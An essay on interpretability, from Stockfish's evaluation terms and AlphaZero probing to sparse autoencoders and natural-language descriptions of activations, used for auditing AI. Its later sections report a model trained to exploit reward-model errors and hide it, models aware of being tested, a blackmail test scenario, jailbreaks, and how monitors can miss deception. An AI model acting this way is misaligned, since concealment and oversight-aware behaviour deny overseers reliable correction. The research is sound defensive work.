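A chess program has a search, which tries out moves and replies, and an evaluation, which scores the positions they lead to. Stockfish's old evaluation calculated most of its terms for White, then for Black, and subtracted one from the other, as the code on a University of Vermont course page shows. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes what the terms measured. Mobility, for instance, depended on how many safe squares each piece could move to. King safety depended on the pawns around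 the king, the weak squares near it and the enemy pieces that could attack.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) prints the terms for a position from the 40th move of a game. Positive numbers favour White, and 1 is roughly the value of a pawn:

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame | What is on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 | White has one pawn fewer |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 | Black has two pawns that no white pawn can stop; White has none |
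| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 | White's pieces have more safe squares |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 | Black's threats are more serious |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 | Both kings are exposed, White's slightly more |
| Six smaller terms together | +0.01 | −0.18 | Details of how each type of piece is placed |
| Sum | −1.41 | −2.11 | Black is ahead |

The table leaves out the two remaining terms, which score space and how hard the position is to win. Each term has two values because its importance changes during a game, and Stockfish weighted the two columns by how many pieces were left. Here each side has lost only a knight and some pawns, so the middlegame column counts for most of the score.

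A grandmaster who thinks the evaluation underrates White can look for the term that is wrong. Suppose White can easily block both of Black's passed pawns. Without the passed-pawn term, the middlegame sum is −0.62, so more than half of Black's lead came from that term. A programmer could then read the rules for passed pawns, find out why they overrated these two, and change the rules.

Pálsson and Björnsson similarly took a set of 100,000 positions and examined by hand those in which the old evaluation and the network clearly favored opposite sides. The old evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, which they traced to its king-safety term. The network's evaluations of these attacks were more realistic, but it had no term they could read to find out why.

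### Frozen, then deleted

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added the network, which calculates a score from basic inputs, mainly which piece is on which square. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead can expect to score about 64 percent. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network added about 90 points in the first tests. In one test, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Version 12 used the network by default and kept the old evaluation as an option.

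The developers stopped improving the old code but hoped to get new inputs for the network or ideas for the search from it. In July 2023, five releases later, they deleted it. In their note, which Next Chess Move reproduces, they called the old evaluation "probably the best of its class" but explained that these ideas had produced no results and that the evaluation took up about 25 percent of the code. By then, the engine used it only for positions in which one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy.

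The developers tested the removal in three matches of 100,000 games. Without the old code, the engine was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. In the worst match, it lost 676 more games than it won. These differences are tiny, but all three were larger than chance would explain. In *About removal of classical evaluation*, a discussion among users and programmers, one person complained that a proposal to simplify the code would normally have failed with such results. Another replied that a second, smaller network now did the old evaluation's job and gained more points than the old code had.

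The announcement of Stockfish 16.1 lists the removal among the improvements and reports a gain of up to 27 points over the previous version. The removal can't explain that gain, since on its own it lowered the engine's rating by about two points. The release also included the smaller network and two updates to the main network's design.

Few fields have as good a test of correctness as chess. The result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's concepts, so Stockfish's developers could measure the effect of deleting a quarter of their code to within about one Elo point. By contrast, the Gene Ontology's curators may need a laboratory experiment to settle a single annotation. Games can also test individual concepts. *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum post that copies parts of Stockfish's documentation, links to a spreadsheet showing how many Elo points various evaluation terms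 contributed. But a match tests a whole program, so it can show that the network evaluates positions better overall without showing what it does better.

### What the users lost

Some users thought strength was the wrong measure. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), a TalkChess forum discussion, the programmer amchess announced that ShashChess, a variant of Stockfish, would keep the old evaluation. Amchess argued that the old evaluation's terms matched the ideas in traditional strategy books, so a trainer could switch some off to suit a student's level. Amchess added that players could compare the old evaluation with the network's to discover patterns the books had missed, and reported knowing many grandmasters who found this useful.

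Another participant in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy, replied that the old evaluation had never played like a human, and that anyone who wanted it could run an old version. This is a fair answer to most of the complaint. A third user tested Stockfish 16 with the network switched off and found that it still ranked among the top 15 or so programs.

The old terms had also stopped explaining Stockfish's choices long before the developers deleted them. From version 12 onwards, the table of terms that a user could print described an evaluation that no longer decided most moves. For version 14.1, Pálsson and Björnsson looked for the weighted sum of old terms that best predicted the network's scores, and they report that it explained less than half of the variation. The contributions in their table add up to about three quarters, so the exact figure is doubtful, but even the higher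 figure leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

King safety fitted especially badly, accounting for 8.6 percent of the variation in the old evaluation's scores but only 1.9 percent in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson think the network has found a better way of judging the king's safety, since it assesses attacks more accurately than the old term did. An auditor who looked only at the 1.9 percent figure might conclude that the network neglects the king.

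### Stockfish's terms as a measuring instrument

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used Stockfish's terms to study the network in AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero starts with random numbers and learns only by playing against itself, so any human concepts in its network must have come from playing the game.

Stockfish's code could label the thousands of positions that a probe needs, because every term was already a rule for turning a position into a number. McGrath and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish 8, an older version, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers and for versions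 saved at different points in training.

For a concept with a numerical value, such as mobility, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and w and b are the numbers the probe learns. Training also penalises large weights, so the probe uses as few activations as possible.

For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, their accuracy rose through the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. McGrath and colleagues also examined which concepts predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, meaning its estimate of who would win:

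| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space began to predict the evaluation |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict it, much more strongly from 32,000 |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopted the common opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books |

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the study's co-authors, compared games between these versions before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, while the version from step 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them. The next improvement he noticed was in king safety. His assessment is good supporting evidence because he based it on the network's play and not on the probes.

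### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing. The board determines every one of these concepts, so a description of the board already carries all the information about them. In terms of mutual information, with C for the concept:

I(C, board) = H(C)

No layer of the network can add information about the position beyond what the raw board already contains. A sufficiently powerful probe could calculate king safety from the board alone, so its success would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues therefore used simple probes and compared the results with two baselines, the raw input and an untrained network. Where a probe does much better on the trained network than on either baseline, training has made the concept easier to read. The probe can support this finding, but not the broader claim that the network knows about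 king safety.

A successful probe still doesn't establish that the network uses the concept. Stockfish's "imbalance" term rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Probes could detect imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and the term contributed almost nothing to predictions of the evaluation. An auditor who probed only an early layer would have listed imbalance among the network's concepts without learning that it probably plays no direct part in the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that even the concepts that do predict the evaluation are only correlated with it.

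Low scores are hard to interpret too. As AlphaZero became very strong, its activations matched Stockfish's "threats" term better at first, then worse. It seems more likely that the network developed its own way of assessing threats, as Stockfish's network apparently did with king safety, than that it stopped assessing them.

One probe's largest errors also suggest a fault in the labels. The probe predicted Stockfish's total score, and in 12 of its worst misses it rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture the black queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network took the coming capture into account, whereas Stockfish's evaluation left such captures to its search. If so, these predictions were counted as errors because they reflected information that the old evaluation lacked.

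The old vocabulary also limited what they could find. Accuracy levelled off halfway through the network, so the later layers were presumably doing something that none of the named concepts covered. An automatic method for finding recurring patterns in the activations found some in these layers, but most remain unexplained.

### Teaching grandmasters a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't have. Since nobody could label examples of these, they used AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero considers a position, its search explores many lines of play and settles on one. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along a rejected line, z⁻, and looked for a list of weights v such that

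v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Among the lists that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, to leave out anything irrelevant. They were thus looking for something that the better plan had more of throughout. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidate concepts, so they kept only those they could teach to an early version of AlphaZero. This version had to rarely choose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The requirement that its moves rarely match the final version's before training eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

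Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour works because Black's pawn move weakens the king's defences. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

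All four grandmasters improved, although the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues had tested for a similar effect in the student network, which improved much less when it trained on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is probably a good guide to the best move.

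The concepts remain hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, and admit that this may not capture it fully. Although the concept was chosen for being new to people, concepts that already had names, including Stockfish's, made it easier to describe. Schut and colleagues calculated how it related to them, and the strongest clues were its links to "space" and to recapturing pieces.

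### Newer chess networks

Later researchers have tried to find out what a network uses as well as what it contains. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews some of this work. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found that a language model trained only on lists of chess moves had learned a representation of the board and used it in its calculations. The same year, Jenner and colleagues found that the network of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, looks ahead to future moves.

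A network can also rank one move highest in its middle layers and then output another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives the probabilities of Leela's moves in one position, read from successive layers. A capture on e3 led with 51 percent at layer 8 but ended with 0.17 percent, while a check on h2 rose from 23 to 93 percent. If a probe at layer 8 had found a concept that favours the capture, that concept would have explained the final choice poorly.

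Named concepts are also used to check lists of concepts that networks learn without labels. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes such a list, with 16,384 items, for a network that imitates human players of different strengths. It compares the items with 93 labelled chess concepts, because a list can reproduce the network's activations accurately without capturing anything about chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) makes a similar check using the rules of chess, which allow a more precise test of a label than most other subjects do. For example, if an item seems to stand for squares that a knight attacks, a program can work out which squares those are, then count how often the item is right and how many squares it misses.

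Another useful test is Chess960, which keeps the normal rules but shuffles the pieces on the back row. A hand-written term such as mobility has the same definition in both games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that one network with a grandmaster-level rating of 2750 in ordinary chess fell to nearly amateur level in Chess960. Concepts that a probe finds in ordinary games may therefore depend on familiar patterns. This isn't true of every network, though. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 improved at Chess960 as well.

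Making a network easier to study need not weaken it. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a design that lets researchers analyse what the network does square by square, and the design raised Leela's strength by more than 100 Elo points. But a square is much simpler than a concept such as king safety, so researchers still have to find the concepts.

Stockfish's developers have brought some familiar ideas back as inputs. In November 2025 they added threats, inputs that record which pieces attack which others, according to a development note on Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025). Stockfish 19, released in 2026, added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some of the threat inputs as redundant. Anyone can read the definitions of these inputs, and the developers can remove one, retrain the network and play another 100,000 games. But they can no longer print a table showing the exact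 share of a position's score that is due to threats.

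## Sparse autoencoders: building a list of concepts from a trained model

Researchers could look for king safety and mobility in AlphaZero because Stockfish's programmers had already defined those concepts in code. Nobody has a comparable set of definitions for everything a language model deals with. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of items, called features, and rewrites the model's activations using only a few of them at a time. Researchers try to name the features after the network has learned them.

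### Three concepts in two numbers

Researchers use a second network because single units often seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous example, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units stores each concept as a pattern across several units, so each unit takes part in several unrelated patterns.

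An invented model with only two activations can store three concepts this way:

| Word | Activations | City | Weekday | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aspirin | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first activation is the same for Tuesday and aspirin. The second is positive for weekdays and negative for medicines, two unrelated categories. Neither activation can sensibly have a one-word label. The three columns on the right show what a sparse autoencoder should produce from these two activations.

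It does this in two steps, which *BehaviorBox* (2025) writes out for an autoencoder that helps to compare language models. An encoder turns the activations x into feature values f, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the numbers in W and b. In the most common design, training looks for the values that minimise

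‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this term keeps the encoder from producing features that don't preserve the original activations. The second part, weighted by λ, is a penalty on active features that keeps most of them at zero.

For the word "Dublin", the encoder multiplies the activations (1, 0) by the city pattern (1, 0) and gets 1. The weekday and medicine patterns each give −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then returns 1 times the city pattern, an exact copy of the input. If λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.1, all from the penalty.

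The result is worse when two concepts occur together. Suppose the word "Dublin" appears in a sentence about a flight on Tuesday, and the model adds the two patterns to get (0.5, 0.87). The encoder now gives city and weekday 0.5 each, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), half the correct values. Storing many concepts in few numbers works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. If two concepts always occur together in the training texts, no method of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

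Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and extracted lists of up to 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This demonstration made many people hope that researchers could soon list everything a model knew.

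### Labels without an author

Training produces features with numbers for names, so labelling them is a separate job, usually for another language model:

1. Software collects the passages on which a feature is most active.
2. A language model reads them and writes a label, such as "names of cities".
3. A second model gets the label and some new passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature.
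4. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

A label can get a good score without describing the feature well. The label comes from the strongest activations, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted when they reviewed the method in 2025 that the weaker ones often don't seem to mean anything. The test in step 3 can also be too easy. If the passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, hardly any will mention a city, and a feature that misses half the world's cities can still get a high score for "names of cities". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for such gaps with new passages that resemble the ones a feature responds to, and many features that people find easy to interpret did badly on this test.

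Average scores can also mislead, because they count rare features as much as common ones. Suppose nine features each score 0.9 and are active on one word in a thousand, while a tenth scores 0.2 and is active on every other word. The average score is 0.83. Weighted by how often each feature is active, it drops to 0.21, which better describes what an auditor will find in a random sentence. Smith and colleagues recommend looking at scores weighted this way.

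A label is also weaker evidence than a concept's name in SNOMED CT, which records what the ontology's developers meant by the concept. A feature has no intended meaning, so a mismatch between its label and its behaviour only shows that the labelling model produced an inaccurate label.

### An inventory that depends on the run

A sparse autoencoder seems to partly restore the inventory of concepts that was lost in the switch to learned representations. An auditor can search its list for "deception" or "hydroxyzine" much as one would search an ontology. But an ontology is the list the reasoner itself works from, while a sparse autoencoder's list is another program's incomplete description of the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in their longest list.

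The list also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and texts and changed only those numbers. For one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, they compared lists of 131,000 features and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared. They saw the same effect in three models and several designs. The design with the penalty described above was more stable than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of the largest values, even when both had equally few active features.

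Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be mistaken for the features the model "truly" uses. So a failed search proves little to an auditor. If the list has no feature for forging documents, another run might have produced one. More training data may not solve the problem either, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

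Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the list is complete and whether its items are basic units. To test completeness, they inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace features the smaller one already had, but others improved its reconstructions, so they must have carried information it lacked. To test whether features were basic, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's features. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

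This need not count against the Einstein feature, since an ontology can also define Einstein as a scientist from Germany and keep an entry for him. But the ontology records how that entry is built from the others, while the sparse autoencoder lists "Einstein" as one more item, and it took a second round of training to find the connection. Leask and colleagues reasonably suggest choosing a list length to suit the task, but this means there is no single answer to how many concepts a model has.

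The list is even less useful for checking consistency. It has no "is a" links, no domains and no statements that two features are mutually exclusive, so a reasoner can't find contradictions in it. Someone could write disjointness rules for the labels, as for a concept bottleneck, but a violation might mean that the model is confused, that a label is wrong, or that the sentence mentions both things.

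### How "short" stopped starting with S

Under the Gene Ontology's true path rule, whatever belongs to a subclass also belongs to the class above it. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to break this rule. They describe a feature that is active on words starting with S but not on "short", because the autoencoder has a narrower feature for that word. They call this "feature absorption".

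It is a consequence of the penalty on active features. Suppose the model represents "short" by adding two patterns, one for starting with S and one for the word itself:

| Word | Features without absorption | Total | Features with absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snake | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 | "starts with S" = 1 | 1 |
| short | "starts with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | 2 | "short" = 1 | 1 |

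In the version with absorption, the decoder's pattern for "short" already includes the pattern for S. The decoder can still rebuild the activations perfectly, and the penalty is lower because one feature does the work of two. Absorption can also be partial. With δ for its degree, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), the total for "short" is

(1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ

Any increase in δ lowers the penalty and leaves the reconstruction error at zero, so training pushes towards full absorption whenever the narrower concept occurs at all. Many implementations prevent the decoder's patterns from growing longer, in which case the total under full absorption is √2, about 1.41, which is still lower than 2.

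An auditor could easily miss this. Suppose a company monitors its AI agent with a feature labelled "deception". If the list also has a feature for forged invoices, the general feature may activate on every other kind of lie but not when the agent forges an invoice. The label would still score well, because everything that activates the feature is deception. The company could close the gap by declaring forged invoices a kind of deception and watching both features, but someone would have to discover the narrower feature first, and the company would be writing an ontology by hand.

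Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing the length of the list or the strength of the penalty wasn't enough to solve the problem. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which must also rebuild the activations from just the first part of the list. This requirement favors keeping general features intact, and it seems to have reduced absorption substantially.

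### Searching a model for a hidden objective

These faults might be tolerable if the lists helped people learn about a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this by planting a secret in a model and having four teams investigate it without knowing what the secret was.

Language-model developers often train with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, even where their scoring is mistaken. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was trained. The model first read made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes with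 chocolate, but others were harmful, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

Researchers have continued to use the exercise to test auditing tools. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model for anyone to study, and other researchers have replaced the human teams with AI agents. To win, an agent must go beyond noticing the chocolate and discover the root cause, which is that the model knows about the reward models' errors and is exploiting them.

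According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other texts. The first autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents search for incriminating documents.

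The 2026 experiment supports this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on general text and gave it to agents powered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The autoencoder did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any version of the test. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents that could search only the texts from the first stage of training often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and searched there.

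Ordinary text search is therefore hard to beat when the auditor has the data and the secret is written in it. A company's own auditors might be in that position, but outsiders seldom are, and a model can learn an aim that no single document states. The evidence also comes from only one planted secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 56 models, each trained to have a hidden behaviour that it does not disclose when asked.

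### A practical test at Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues chose a more ordinary task, recognising users who want help with something harmful. To make it harder, they added a "jailbreak", a passage designed to get round the model's safeguards, to some harmful requests and made some harmless ones look dangerous, for instance by asking for a word count of a harmful text. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

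They had expected features to do well here. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it might latch onto accidental patterns in the training examples, whereas a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. The results went the other way:

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar examples |
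| One feature | Failed even on the training examples |
| About 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of example, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Features adapted to chat data | Closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe |
| Ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations | Significantly worse on unfamiliar examples |

The last row suggests why. That probe had the same freedom as the first one but worked on the decoder's copy of the activations, so the copy must have lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the sparse autoencoder had failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe may combine many smaller ones.

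The features did help the team find a fault in their data. By looking at which features the detectors relied on, they noticed that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have made the ordinary probe look better, since it could otherwise have learned to look for brackets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler tools to find similar faults in data. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, adds that newer autoencoders were no better for probing, even though they had smaller reconstruction errors, which much of the research on sparse autoencoders had aimed for.

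The probe's win isn't very surprising, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples of what to detect, while the autoencoder had to isolate harmful intent without labels. The comparison is fair for an auditor who knows what to worry about, but it is much weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought of. Smith and colleagues accept this. They stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the DeepMind team's wider retreat from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring progress.

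### Activations in plain language

A feature list can describe an activation only in terms of the features it contains, and someone must then interpret the combination. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a method that describes activations in sentences instead.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation, a list of numbers h from the middle or later layers, and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version ĥ is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this as the fraction of variance explained:

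FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A pair that always returned the average would score 0, and one that copied every activation perfectly would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text omits a good part of what is in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained them on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, then penalised them for drifting too far from that style. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the impression of reading an inner monologue therefore comes partly from the summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French.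 The activations rebuilt from these versions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited a description to see how the edit affected the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, had the second model convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, about half the time Opus ended the next line with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it. This is fairly good evidence that the description captured something Opus was using.

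The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers found these patterns in claims they could compare with the text. Nobody can check claims about inferences the model hasn't stated in the same way, and those are the claims auditors most want to read.

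A reasoner would help little here. When the researchers rewrote descriptions to remove contradictions, the activations rebuilt from them were substantially worse. The contradictory statements evidently carried information, so an auditor who insists on a consistent description will get a less informative one.

### What the descriptions have found

The best results led to evidence outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the mention of vodka in the user's message, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

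In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on it. Sparse-autoencoder features supported this account. One for "ends in 91" was active before the tool ran, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. When the two methods are used together this way, the descriptions supply a hypothesis and the features provide a way to trace causes.

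The researchers also used descriptions to look for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, since it might behave better then than with real users. They examined descriptions of 50 words from each of Opus's responses and counted a response if any description referred to an evaluation. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned an evaluation in its written reasoning. Dubach reports a rate of 26 percent on one programming test, compared with less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations.

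These figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model thinks it is in a test. In a scenario where Opus could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than Opus's own writing did, mainly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response.

In the search for the hidden objective, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data. An agent would get the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions would refer to this as a known bias of reward models. Dubach puts the success rate at 12 to 15 percent, four to five times that of the alternatives. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it already contained whatever the target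 had learned about the Oxford study.

### Full inventories or leads

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them "a valuable tool" and describe a new type. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview using features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Other ways of reading activations are also improving. The Jacobian lens translates a model's intermediate state into words by estimating how that state affects what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

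Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. Lindsey's reasons for the shift are also the strongest argument for continuing to look inside models at all. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Auditors who rely on what a model writes will therefore see less of what it does.

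A tool can be useful for this kind of work even if it is incomplete and often wrong, as long as its suggestions can be checked. In the case of the Russian answers, for example, the faulty training data confirmed the explanation. Sparse autoencoders and plain-language descriptions are much less useful for certifying that a model *lacks* some concept or aim, since neither can account for everything in the activations.

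Cammarata, who helped to discover the cat-and-car unit, now argues that researchers gave up too early on reading networks directly. Cammarata thinks most units that seemed to mix unrelated concepts had grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the cases examined have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones. A unit's positive and negative values count as separate cases. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of units by its most generous measure.

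If this holds up, auditors could study the parts a network computes with and wouldn't need a list that changes with every training run. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Even a network of perfectly legible units would have no declared relations between them. An auditor could see that one unit detects sparrows and another detects birds, but would still have to test whether the model treats every sparrow as a bird.

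## Class membership in language models: tests from outside and inside

In an ontology, stating once that sparrows are a kind of bird is enough to apply everything the ontology states about birds to every sparrow. Nobody has written such a statement into a language model. Researchers can ask a model questions and see whether it answers as if it had one, or they can change its activations and see which answers change.

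### Questions drawn from ontologies

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *OntoURL*, turned 40 expert-written ontologies, including the Gene Ontology, into 58,981 questions and put them to 20 open models. Some questions concern facts that an ontology states. Others concern facts that only follow from it, which a reasoner worked out beforehand. The best model overall, Qwen2.5-72B, got these results:

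| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Link between two classes, stated in the ontology | 92.6% |
| Link between two classes, inferred | 92.1% |
| Class of an individual, stated | 92.6% |
| Class of an individual, inferred | 77.5% |
| What follows from formal if-then rules | 75.6% |
| True or false, in the type of logic behind OWL | 68.4% |

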